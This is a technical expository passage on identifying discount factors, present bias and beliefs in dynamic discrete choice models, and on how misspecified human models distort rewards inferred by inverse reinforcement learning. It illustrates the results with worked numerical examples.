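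### Two discount factors for one record

The clinic example is unusually simple because not registering leads to no further choices. In most decisions, every option leads to further choices, whose value also depends on the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction on rewards then narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, though not necessarily to one, if the analyst rules out values very close to 1.

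For instance, suppose a new policy improves people's prospects by 1 unit next year and worsens them by 1 unit the year after. It changes the log-odds of choosing some option today by

$$\gamma - \gamma^2.$$

If the analyst observes a change of 0.24, the discount factor could be 0.4 or 0.6. At 0.4, people care less about both the gain and the loss than they would at 0.6, and the two differences cancel out. A second restriction can rule out one of these values. If another policy improves prospects only next year, by 1 unit, and changes the log-odds by 0.6, only a discount factor of 0.6 fits both changes.

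The first policy also lets the analyst test the model. Since $\gamma - \gamma^2$ never exceeds 0.25, no discount factor could produce a change of 0.3. An analyst who observed such a change would know that the restriction or some other part of the model was wrong. Without an exclusion restriction, the model can fit any choices, so it cannot fail such a test.

Abbring and Daljord show that the data determine a single discount factor in optimal stopping problems, where one option ends the process, and in renewal problems, where one option resets it, as replacing a worn-out engine does. They also put an upper limit on the number of possible discount factors in a wider class of problems where the effects of today's choice eventually disappear.

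Their result corrects a common misreading of Magnac and Thesmar, who proved that a certain exclusion restriction leaves only one possible discount factor. Abbring and Daljord give the example of a housing study by Bayer and colleagues (2016). Last year's amenities in a neighbourhood help residents predict how it will change, but they do not affect how pleasant it is to live there now. Bayer and colleagues cite Magnac and Thesmar for the claim that such a variable is enough to identify the discount factor.

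However, Magnac and Thesmar's restriction applies instead to what they call the current value, which is the difference in value between two plans. One plan is to choose some option now and the reference option next year, and the other is to choose the reference option both times. Both plans then continue with the best available choices. The excluded variable must not change this difference. The equation for $\gamma$ is then linear and has one solution, but it is hard to think of a real variable that meets the condition. Under the restriction that Bayer and colleagues actually had, the data identify only a set of possible discount factors.

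Abbring and Daljord report that Komarova and colleagues (2018) also found a single discount factor without any exclusion restriction, by assuming a formula for the rewards. But according to Norets and Tang, even with such a formula, an analyst who does not know the exact distribution of people's passing tastes can only narrow the discount factor to a set of values, and if that distribution is almost unrestricted, every value from 0 to 1 remains possible.

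### Plans that a later self abandons

A single discount factor cannot describe someone who abandons her own plans, as Alice did at the donut store. Economists usually model this kind of present bias by quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If $u_t$ is the reward in year $t$, the person acts to maximise

$$u_t + \beta\delta u_{t+1} + \beta\delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots$$

$\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, like $\gamma$, and $\beta$ is an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. The formula approximates the smoother hyperbolic curve that Evans and colleagues used to model their diners, and it reduces to ordinary discounting when $\beta = 1$.

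A third number, $\tilde\beta$, is the value of $\beta$ that she expects her future selves to have. A sophisticated person like Beth has $\tilde\beta = \beta$, and a fully naive one like Alice has $\tilde\beta = 1$. Values in between describe partial naivety. This belief family has one parameter, and the only mistake it allows is about her own later choices.

Suppose $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.95$, and a check-up costs a woman 1 and brings her a benefit of 1.5 a year later. If she could go today, she would value the benefit at $0.57 \times 1.5 = 0.86$, which is less than the cost, so she would not go. Going next year looks worthwhile to her today, because she discounts the cost to 0.57 and the benefit to 0.81, a net gain of 0.24. If she has to register this year at a cost of 0.2, the naive woman registers and then doesn't go. The sophisticated woman foresees that she wouldn't go, so she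 does not register. She would pay up to 0.24 for an arrangement that forced her to go next year, which the naive woman thinks she doesn't need.

To separate $\beta$ from $\delta$, the analyst has to observe how a person responds to prospects at different distances in the future. Improving next year's prospects by 1 unit is worth $\beta\delta$ to her today, and the same improvement a year later is worth $\beta\delta^2$. If the analyst could isolate these effects and found them to be 0.57 and 0.54, their ratio would give $\delta$ of about 0.95, and therefore $\beta$ of about 0.6. The first number alone would give only the product $\beta\delta$. Naivety is harder to detect because it works through the choices she expects to make later, which she may never make.

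### The mammography dispute

In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2015) applied this model to women's decisions about mammograms, to judge how much present bias and naivety matter. They assumed that women know the real probabilities of what will happen to them. The unknowns are the rewards, $\beta$, $\tilde\beta$ and $\delta$.

Their exclusion restriction separates facts about a woman that can affect both her current reward and her prospects from facts that affect only her prospects. As a hypothetical example, her mother's age at death might help her predict her own future health without making a mammogram any more or less unpleasant today.

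Each restriction adds an equation. Imagine that women choose only whether to have a mammogram, that there are four types of woman, and that the excluded variable has two values. This makes eight states. The choice frequencies give eight equations, and requiring the reward to be the same for both values of the excluded variable gives four more. There are 11 unknowns, eight rewards and three time parameters, so the analyst has one equation to spare. Fang and Wang claimed that with at least four such restrictions, almost all data that the model can generate determine every parameter. (Their published condition counted the restrictions too generously, and the version here includes a later correction.)

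Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, argue that this claim is void. Fang and Wang's proof starts from a theorem about systems with more equations than unknowns. The theorem implies that, under a certain condition, no parameter values fit any conceivable table of data outside a negligible set of exceptions. Fang and Wang reasoned that the true parameter values must fit, since they generated the data, and concluded that no others do. But every table that the model can generate is one of the exceptions, so the theorem implies nothing about how many sets of parameter values fit the data an analyst would have.

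Abbring and Daljord illustrate the gap with an example in which three observations all equal the sum of two unknowns. Most sets of three numbers would fit no pair of unknowns, but any set that the model can produce fits infinitely many pairs, as the commuter's morning and evening drives did. In their second example, two observations both equal a single unknown, which the data always determine. Fang and Wang's argument applies equally to both examples, so it cannot show whether the data determine a model's unknowns. Abbring and Daljord add that Fang and Wang never checked the condition their theorem requires.

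The comment refutes the proof but does not show that the model's parameters cannot be determined from data. A later paper, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), finds that data can determine the parameters of a related model, which Chan (2017) used to study welfare benefits, and possibly those of Fang and Wang's model as well. Without the proof, the estimates for mammography lack the general guarantee that Fang and Wang offered. They may still be right, but a good fit cannot establish that, because other combinations of rewards, impatience and naivety might fit equally well.

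### What the approach of a deadline reveals

Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gets a firmer result for decisions with a last period, such as retirement. If rewards stay the same from year to year, and someone in the same situation chooses differently at 45 and at 59, the change must come from how much time is left. Tsubota uses such changes to derive explicit formulas for $\beta$, $\delta$ and the rewards, so the data determine one value for each instead of a set of possible values. Estimates based on this result performed well in simulations.

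The result also requires that the analyst find actions with equal immediate rewards, that people have correct expectations about the world, and that they be sophisticated. Tsubota explains that without sophistication $\tilde\beta$ could not be determined, because it depends on the choices people expect to make, which choice data don't contain. Tsubota therefore has to fix in advance the only belief parameter in Fang and Wang's family.

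Mahajan and Tarozzi (2019) obtained some of the missing evidence directly. They estimated partial naivety from survey answers about people's beliefs and preferences, and from data on whether people wanted commitment devices, which restrict their own later choices. In the check-up example, the sophisticated woman's willingness to pay to be forced to go is evidence of this kind. These are separating data in the full sense because they let researchers measure the belief instead of assuming its form.

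### When expectations about the world are wrong

All the estimates of impatience above assume that people have rational expectations, or correct beliefs. In the clinic example, suppose women in the first town doubt the announcement and think the new branch has only an even chance of opening. They expect the option of a scan to be worth 1.15, halfway between its values with and without the branch. Their log-odds of registering are only 0.37 higher than in the second town. An analyst who assumes that they believe the announcement infers a discount factor of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and mistakes their doubt for impatience.

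An, Hu and Xiao (2021) drop the assumption of rational expectations and infer people's beliefs from their choices. According to Tsubota, they assume ordinary discounting with a known discount factor, and in models with a last period they hold rewards constant over time. They apply their method to American women aged 39 to 60 who decide each year whether to work. The state variable is household income, divided into three categories.

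Age is useful here because another year of age adds data without adding unknown beliefs, provided that beliefs about income do not change with age. A second environment would bring new unknown beliefs. For each income category and each choice, a woman has a belief about which of the three categories she will be in next year. Each belief takes two free numbers, since its three probabilities sum to one, so the six pairs of income and choice need 12. Rewards add three more if the analyst sets the reward for not working to zero. By this rough count there are 15 unknowns, while women of 22 different ages in three income categories supply 66 choice frequencies.

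The count works only if tastes and beliefs stay the same. If women tire of work as they get older, or learn more about how their incomes change, the method will attribute the resulting change in behaviour to the wrong cause. Tsubota and An, Hu and Xiao also rely on how choices change as time runs out. Tsubota uses this evidence to find the discount parameters and assumes that beliefs are correct, while An, Hu and Xiao use it to find beliefs and assume that the discount factor is known. Neither result shows that this evidence is enough to determine both beliefs and discounting.

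### A rival's next restaurant

Companies can also be wrong about one another. Economists usually model competition over time with an equilibrium, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) defines as one where every firm maximises its value given the strategies of the others. Each firm therefore has correct beliefs about how likely its rivals are to expand. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) relaxed this assumption and applied their method to Burger King.

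They replace it with two assumptions. The first is an exclusion restriction, under which some variable affects what a firm expects its rival to do but does not directly affect the firm's own profit. The second is that the analyst knows the firm's beliefs at two values of that variable.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why they need both. A chain is deciding whether to open a restaurant in each of three towns, which differ only in how close they are to the rival's existing restaurants. If $b$ is the chance it gives to the rival opening there too, its log-odds of opening are

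$$m - cb,$$

where $m$ is the value of having the town to itself and $c$ is the harm that competition does. Let $m = 1$ and $c = 2$, and suppose the chain is right about the two nearer towns but overestimates the threat in the distant one:

| Town | Real chance that the rival opens | Believed chance | How often the chain opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.8 | 0.8 | 35% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 45% |
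| Distant | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The exclusion restriction alone does not determine the chain's beliefs, $c$ or $m$. If the differences between its beliefs were halved, $c$ doubled and $m$ adjusted to match, its choices would stay the same. The walker's two families raised the same difficulty, but here both the scale and the level of the beliefs are unknown. Knowing the chain's beliefs in two towns fixes both. The log-odds in the first two towns are -0.6 and -0.2, so a difference of 0.2 in belief produces a difference of 0.4 in log-odds, which gives $c = 2$ and then $m = 1$. The log-odds of 0 in the distant town then imply a believed chance of 0.5, with no assumption about the form of the mistake.

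An analyst who assumes that the chain's beliefs are correct in all three towns sees it open in the distant town much less often than the lack of competition there would justify. Fitting all three towns by least squares gives $c \approx 0.77$, less than half the true value. The analyst underestimates how much the chain minds competition because it opens less often in the distant town when it wrongly expects competitors there. In Aguirregabiria and Magesan's data, imposing unbiased beliefs also shrank the estimated effect of competition.

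The error can also go the other way. If the rival had a 40 per cent chance of opening in the distant town and the chain thought it had none, the same fit would give $c = 4$. The estimate also depends heavily on the two known beliefs. If the chain really put the chance in the middle town at 0.7 instead of 0.6, the analyst would estimate the harm from competition at half its true size. It is reasonable to assume that a firm is right where it has the most experience, but its choices in those two towns can't confirm this, because two equations in $m$ and $c$ always have a solution.

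### Where to serve at 30–40

Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) studied professional tennis using a model in which the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. As Rawat and Rust describe the model, the state is the score within a game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the belief is about how each direction affects the chance of each possible next score.

The score helps to reveal beliefs because some points matter more than others. Suppose a server wins 60 per cent of points. At 40–0, if she loses the next point, she will still win the game 95 per cent of the time, so winning the point adds only 0.05 to her chance of winning the game. At 30–40, she loses the game if she loses the point, but winning it takes her to deuce, from which she wins 69 per cent of the time, so the point is worth 0.69. If she believes that serving to the left wins 4 more points in 100 than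 serving to the right, this advantage is worth 14 times as much at 30–40 as at 40–0, and under softmax choice it should affect her log-odds of serving left 14 times as strongly. If she just enjoyed serving to the left, her preference would be equally strong at both scores.

This comparison depends on restricting her beliefs. If she could hold a separate belief for every score, such as that serving to the left works better at 30–40 and worse at 40–0, the analyst could explain any pattern of serves. Anderson and colleagues therefore impose a parametric form on beliefs, which Rawat and Rust call reasonable. Real opponents may return differently on important points, so an analyst whose parametric form ignored this could mistake a sensible adjustment for an error.

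Anderson and colleagues conclude that distorted beliefs explain why professional tennis players serve less well than they could. This inference is cleaner than those from mammograms or restaurants because the reward is known, but players could also know what works and fail to act on it. Rawat and Rust write that there is still relatively little work on separating irrational beliefs from an inability to optimise.

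### Assumptions that need the right data

An exclusion restriction is useful only if the data contain variation in which prospects or beliefs change while current rewards do not. If no clinic had announced a new branch, or if the rival's restaurants were equally close to every town, the restriction could be true but would not help. The analyst therefore still needs separating data. The restriction replaces only the step of holding rewards fixed in an experiment, and lets the analyst look for suitable variation in existing records.

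Larger datasets do not remove the need for these assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, with a model of 360 million parameters. Many newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions instead of specifying how the world changes. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened next as what people expected. A false belief about traffic would then appear in the results as a taste for certain roads, as it did for the commuter.

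Field experiments offer some reassurance about the approach as a whole. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin (2006), among others, in which a model estimated only on an experiment's control group accurately predicted the treated group's behaviour. How much an accurate prediction reveals depends on what the treatment changes. Paying women 0.5 on the day of their check-up would raise attendance to 62 per cent under every row of the first table, from the patient woman who values the benefit at 1.05 to the impatient one who values it at 4, so a trial of that payment could not show which row is correct.

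## How far a wrong assumption can distort the inferred rewards

Real people rarely make exactly the mistakes that a researcher's model allows, so it matters whether an almost correct model guarantees almost correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that inferred rewards improve as models of people improve. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the rewards. The theorems behind these seemingly opposite conclusions are compatible because the two papers allow different reward functions and measure error differently.

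### An error tailored to the data

Hong and colleagues suppose that the reward depends on some parameters $\theta$. The analyst assumes that someone with these parameters follows the policy $\tilde\pi$, but she really follows $\pi^*$. The gap between the two in a given state is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi^*(a|s;\theta)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s;\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a|s;\theta)}.$$

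It is zero if the two policies agree, and grows as the model assigns lower probabilities to what she does. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Their first theorem is discouraging because it shows that a tiny error in the analyst's model of how someone chooses can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose someone picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so she prefers high numbers if $\theta$ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The analyst sees her pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact her $\theta$ is near 0, but she vastly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that overvaluing it hardly changes her overall choice probabilities, so the divergence between the analyst's model and her actual behavior is tiny, even though her distribution peaks at 1, the only choice the analyst observed.

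Hong and colleagues prove that such a demonstrator exists for any problem with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model. The divergence can be as small as one likes in every state, while the inferred parameters are wrong by at least half the largest distance between any two possible values. (The theorem as printed claims somewhat more, which can't hold if the estimate falls in the middle of the range.)

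They doubt this would happen in practice, for good reasons. The quirk has to match the observed actions exactly, as if someone had designed it after seeing the data. The data are also unrepresentative, because the interval is so narrow that this person would almost never pick a number inside it. A few more observations would reveal her taste for low numbers.

### When the error stays in proportion

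Their main theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Then

$$\mathbb E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb E_{s}\big[D(s)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one, and the average on the right is over the states she visits, with $D(s)$ computed at $\theta^*$.

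With unlimited data, we can see why if we score each candidate parameter by the average log-probability that the model gives to her actions. The true parameter scores lower than her real policy by the average divergence, and no parameter can score higher than her real policy. The best-fitting parameter therefore scores higher than the true one by at most that divergence. Since the score drops by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ at a distance $d$ from its peak, the true parameter can't be far from the best-fitting one.

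This version of the argument needs the curvature only on average over her choices. Suppose the lake walker values the far side at 2 and believes every probability is halfway between its true value and one half. The analyst assumes that her beliefs are correct, and observes her equally often where the ice holds 90 per cent of the time and where it holds 50 per cent of the time. At the true reward, the analyst's model predicts that she crosses on 69 per cent of visits to the safer ice and 50 per cent of visits to the other. She actually crosses on 60 and 50 per cent, so the average divergence is 0.0093 nats. If the analyst knows that the reward lies between 1 and 3, $c$ is about 0.082 and the error in the inferred reward can't exceed 0.48. The analyst actually infers a reward of 1.66, an error of 0.34.

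The guarantee depends on that known range. Someone who values the far side very highly already crosses almost every time, so valuing it even more would hardly change her behaviour, and the curve flattens. If the reward could be as high as 10, $c$ would fall to 0.0023 and the bound would rise to 2.8.

Log-concavity can also fail outright. Roughly, it requires that an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises does not become attractive again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues give an example where this holds, since making chocolate better never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. They also give a counterexample on a nine-square grid, where moving up is best if a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so two quite different rewards can explain the same upward move.

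### Eighty nats

To apply the theorem, the analyst needs to know how large the divergence might be. For someone who plans by the soft Bellman equation with false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues derive the bound

$$\mathbb E_s[D(s)] \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P .$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the belief error. For each state and action, the analyst adds up the differences between the believed and assumed probabilities of each next state. The belief error is the largest of these totals.

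With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a belief error of 0.1 (five percentage points of misplaced probability), the bound is 80 nats, which is too large to rule anything out. With rewards between -1 and 1, action values can differ by at most 20, so softmax choice gives every action a probability of at least about $e^{-21}$. Two such policies can therefore differ by at most about 21 nats, whatever beliefs they are based on.

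The bound is informative only when the belief error is below about 0.026. To guarantee a divergence as small as the walker's 0.0093, the error would have to be about 0.00001. A similar bound for short-sightedness replaces $(1-\gamma)^2$ with the product of $1-\gamma$ for the real and the assumed discount factors, and $\Delta_P$ with the difference between the two factors. If the walker's discount factor is 0.8 and the analyst assumes 0.9, this bound is 40 nats, which is also uninformative.

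Both results establish that the divergence vanishes as the analyst's assumption approaches the truth. But the main theorem bounds the squared error of the reward, so even where log-concavity holds, making the belief error a hundred times smaller makes the bound on the reward error only ten times smaller.

### Grid worlds and a landing pad

The bounds are so loose that the experiments are better evidence about errors of ordinary size. Hong and colleagues used three grid worlds of 32 squares. A simulated person tries to reach a goal worth 3, but at each step she has a 30 per cent chance of moving in a direction she did not choose. She can also stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava traps her with no reward. The analyst knows everything except the value of the goal, which could be anything from 1 to 4, and assumes that her planning is noisily optimal and her beliefs are correct.

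In one version she underestimates how often she will slip, so she heads for the goal along dangerous routes. In another she discounts the future too heavily and favours the waypoint. In both, the error in the inferred value rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences never produced large errors. The belief error predicted the error in the inferred value less reliably than the divergence did, because the same misjudgment of slipping changed behaviour much more in one grid than in the others.

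The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander with a movable landing pad, where the unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. The imitator, like the people, failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. They treated the imitator as the true demonstrator and inferred the pad's position using a series of assumed models, which mixed near-optimal play with growing amounts of the imitator's play. The inferred position became more accurate as the mixture approached the imitator. Some improvement was inevitable, because the last model in the series is the demonstrator itself. The useful finding is that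 no small error in the assumed model caused a large jump in the inferred position.

Each of these tests has one unknown reward parameter with a narrow range. In the grid worlds, the error could never exceed 2. The tests are good evidence that ordinary mistakes do not behave like the adversarial quirk, but they could not show what happens when the analyst knows little about the form of the reward.

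### Ranking policies instead of measuring parameters

Skalse and Abate object to judging an inferred reward by how far its parameters are from those of the true reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves the parameters a long way without changing how policies are ranked. If the rewards are very small, replacing them with their negatives reverses every ranking but hardly moves the parameters.

They ask instead whether the inferred reward puts policies in the right order. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an assumed model robust to the true process if it meets the following condition. Whenever the model with reward $R_1$ and the true process with reward $R_2$ produce the same policy, $R_1$ and $R_2$ must be equivalent, for instance by ranking all policies alike. (The model must also be able to explain every policy that the true process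 can produce, and must recover an equivalent reward when it is correct.)

Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when the analyst can turn one into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplying by a positive constant, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. By this standard, a softmax model is robust to a wrong noise level, which only multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive constant, but not to any other error.

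A weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward. One version of the softmax model assumes that people plan as though they will always choose perfectly later. It meets this standard whenever a person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Someone with false beliefs may take a worse action most often, so this result does not cover her.

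### One hundredth of a discount factor

Skalse and Abate's argument about discounting needs only three places. Suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 0 to her, or go by way of a cafe. Reaching the cafe gives her a reward of $a$, and walking home from it gives her $b$ one step later. Her log-odds of choosing the cafe are $a + \gamma b$. Once she is there, she can only go home, so she makes no later choice that would reveal $b$. She goes to the cafe on 73 per cent of days, so $a + \gamma b = 1$. Her real discount factor is 0.90, but the analyst assumes 0.91. All these rewards fit:

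| Inferred $a$ | Inferred $b$ | Value of the cafe route at 0.91 | Value at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10.1 | -10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| -181 | 200 | 1 | -1 |

The rows differ by potential shaping. Starting from any reward that fits, the analyst can add $0.91x$ on reaching the cafe and subtract $x$ on leaving it. These changes cancel at the assumed discount factor but leave $0.01x$ at her real one. Since $x$ can be any number, the remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward and reverse its sign, as in the last row. If the error in the discount factor is smaller, a larger $x$ has the same effect. The argument assumes nothing about the model except that potential shaping does not change its predictions.

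A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, as Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 after presuming the opposite in 2023. Their 2024 paper measures the disagreement between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where their rankings are reversed. If the assumed and real discount factors differ at all, and actions make some difference in the environment, no bound below 0.5 holds for the disagreement between the inferred and real rewards. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee of 0.5 would be nearly useless.

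The theorem concerns what an analyst can guarantee, so some inferences may still be right. For example, a program set to favor small rewards would return about 0.55 for $a$ and 0.50 for $b$, and the cafe route would then be worth 0.995 at her real discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of badly matched rewards is enough to violate their definition, even if most pairs cause no problems.

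### Firm and slippery ground

A similar result holds for dynamics, and one of Skalse and Abate's examples shows why. On slippery ground, pressing Right moves a player straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives -1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a player who thinks the ground is slippery behaves identically under either. On firm ground, pressing Right always moves her straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward function and -1 under the second.

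A tiny error in the assumed beliefs is again enough to distort the inferred rewards if the rewards can be large. Suppose falling into the lake is worth an unknown $f$ instead of 0. The walker's choices where the ice holds nine times in ten showed that crossing was worth 1.9 to her, so an analyst who assumes her beliefs are correct concludes that $0.9r + 0.1f = 1.9$. The far side could be worth 2.11 and falling in 0, or the far side 11.9 and falling in -88.1. If she actually believes the chance that the ice holds is 89 per cent, the second pair makes crossing worth only 0.9 to her, which is less than turning back. The analyst can't dismiss this pair, because a penalty of 88 for falling through ice isn't obviously unreasonable.

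Correcting a person's false belief can separate rewards that were equivalent while she held it, as Rawat and Rust warned. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that some pairs of these rewards are at the maximum distance of 1 under the corrected dynamics, so they rank policies in opposite orders. This can happen even if the analyst knows exactly what she believed.

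Errors in the observed policy can distort the inferred reward similarly. When someone chooses between two options, an error that changes how often they appear to choose one from 50.2 to 49.8 per cent reverses their apparent preference. In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate prove that no model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward can guarantee the right ranking when the observed policy is slightly wrong. Excluding very small rewards does not help, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of shaping and express only a weak preference.

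### Restricting the rewards

Hong and colleagues' assumptions rule out the rewards that Skalse and Abate use. Every row of the cafe table predicts the same choices, so all the rows fit equally well, and strong log-concavity doesn't allow such flat directions. If $a$ and $b$ can both vary freely, then $c = 0$ and the bound $2/c$ is infinite, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's result.

Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward, and they describe identifiability as a separate issue from sensitivity to a wrong model. The cafe example shows that the two are closely connected, because the ambiguity that is harmless under the assumed discount factor makes a small error in that factor harmful. When a direction is only nearly flat, the bound is large but finite.

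An analyst can therefore avoid the negative result by restricting the rewards so that no two of them predict the same choices under the assumed model but rank policies very differently under the true conditions. Suppose the analyst knows that the cafe is worth nothing and only the walk home has value. Then $a = 0$, which leaves only the second row, and an error of about 1 per cent in the discount factor causes an error of about 1 per cent in $b$. Similarly, if falling through the ice is known to be worth 0, an analyst who assumes a belief of 90 per cent when it is really 89 per cent underestimates the value of the far side by about 1 per cent.

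These small errors can still accumulate over many steps. If the only reward comes after $k$ steps, the inferred value is $(0.90/0.91)^k$ times the true one, which is 5 per cent too low at five steps and 42 per cent too low at 50. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that a reward function with a single rewarded transition has the same best policies under any discount factor, so the error is harmless for choosing a policy. The error matters once there is a second reward to compare, like the waypoint in Hong and colleagues' grids.

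Economists and computer scientists often let the reward depend on the action but not on where it leads. This restriction rules out the trick with diagonal moves, because the analyst can no longer move reward between the possible results of one action. It is not enough, however, because it still allows potential shaping. The shaping term contains the assumed transition probabilities, so if they are wrong, the term does not fully cancel.

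Limiting the size of the rewards helps in a different way. If $b$ is between -5 and 5, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can change the value of the cafe route by at most 0.05. The error can then reverse only slight preferences, at least while the environment stays the same. This doesn't restore the guarantee about rankings, because her real preference for the route might be smaller than 0.05.

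Any restriction has to include the person's real reward function. If the woman enjoys the cafe, an analyst who assumes $a = 0$ will attribute her enjoyment to the walk home. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, so their results don't directly cover the tempted diners.

### Performance under the wrong dynamics

An analyst who only wants a machine to perform well can get a more useful guarantee. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner that watches an expert in one environment and must then act in another, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations in a car with different characteristics. The learner looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did and is otherwise as random as possible.

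They compare this learner with one whose expert used the learner's own environment. If $d$ is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, measured in the same way as $\Delta_P$, the total discounted rewards of the two learners differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d .$$

With the numbers that gave 80 nats, the bound is 9. Total discounted rewards lie between -10 and 10, so the gap can never exceed 20, and the bound rules out more than half of that range. With $d = 0.01$, the bound is 0.9. Viano and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, so a better analysis could not shrink it in general.

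This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because the learner acts only in the environment where it fitted its policy. The theorem does not bound the error in the inferred reward, or the loss if someone uses that reward elsewhere. It also assumes that the expert really acts in the other environment, whereas a person with a false belief acts in the real world but plans for an imaginary one, so how often she visits each state depends on both worlds.

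Another of their results is more relevant to false beliefs. It bounds how much the action probabilities of two softmax planners can differ when the planners have the same rewards but assume different dynamics. With the same numbers and four actions, the bound is about 9.3, but the difference it limits can never exceed 2. Like Hong and colleagues' bound, it is informative only when the beliefs are much closer to reality than in this example.

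Viano and colleagues also propose an algorithm that plans for the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of its own. They report that it performed more steadily than the standard method when the two environments differed.

### Where the estimates settle when no member of the family is right

These theorems mostly compare one assumed model with the truth. An analyst with a belief family instead chooses from many models by fitting the reward and the belief parameters together. If the family is misspecified, more data will not lead to the truth. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the member of the family with the smallest average divergence from the person's real policy. Statisticians call that member's parameters the pseudo-true values. They give the best predictions the family can offer, but the procedure does not ensure that the reward among them is close to the real one.

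If an analyst wrongly assumes that the lake walker's beliefs are correct, the pseudo-true reward is 1.66. Under that assumption, 1.66 fits her behaviour better than the true reward of 2, with an average divergence of 0.0023 nats compared with 0.0093. More data only make the analyst more confident in the wrong reward. After 10,000 visits, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.61 to 1.72.

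The size of the error in the inferred reward depends on how closely the effect of the false belief resembles the effect of a different reward. At the true reward of 2, the model overstates the walker's log-odds of crossing by 0.4 at the safer spot and gets them right at the other. Raising the reward by one unit would raise the model's log-odds by 0.9 at the safer spot and 0.5 at the other. Lowering the reward therefore reduces the error at the safer spot but creates one at the other. The best fit lowers the reward by 0.34, which removes some of the misfit and leaves the rest visible. If no change in the reward could even partly reproduce a false belief's effect on behaviour, the inferred reward would be almost unaffected.

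Now suppose the analyst notices the remaining misfit and makes the reward more flexible by adding a term $w$ for how much the person crossing enjoys being on the ice, whether or not it holds. In the model, crossing is then worth $pr + w$ to her. She actually values it at $0.5 + p$, so the model fits perfectly with $r = 1$ and $w = 0.5$. The analyst has mistaken the effect of her false belief for a love of ice that she doesn't have, and the error in the value of the far side has grown from 0.34 to 1.

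The curvature $c$ that Hong and colleagues' theorem relies on shows the same change. Near the true values, $c$ is about 0.118 when only $r$ can vary. When $w$ can vary too, $c$ falls to about 0.006 in the flattest direction, which lowers the value of the far side and raises the value of the ice. Rewards that differ along that direction predict almost the same choices from her, so even a small error in the assumed beliefs can move the estimate a long way. Adding more reward parameters can lower $c$ but never raise it.

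Extra belief parameters can distort the inferred reward in a similar way if they describe the wrong mistake. For example, the assumption that this walker scales every risk fitted her crossings exactly but gave a reward of 1.5. In both cases the better fit came with a less accurate reward, so an analyst who chose among these models by how well they predict her crossings would choose wrongly.

Before adding $w$ to the model, the analyst could have caught the error by checking whether the estimate changes with the distribution of visits, since a pseudo-true parameter usually does and a true one does not. An analyst who assumes correct beliefs infers a reward of 1.57 if nine in ten visits are to the safer spot, and 1.89 if nine in ten are to the more dangerous one. With $w$ in the model, the estimates are 1 and 0.5 for any mixture of visits, so this check no longer reveals the error either.

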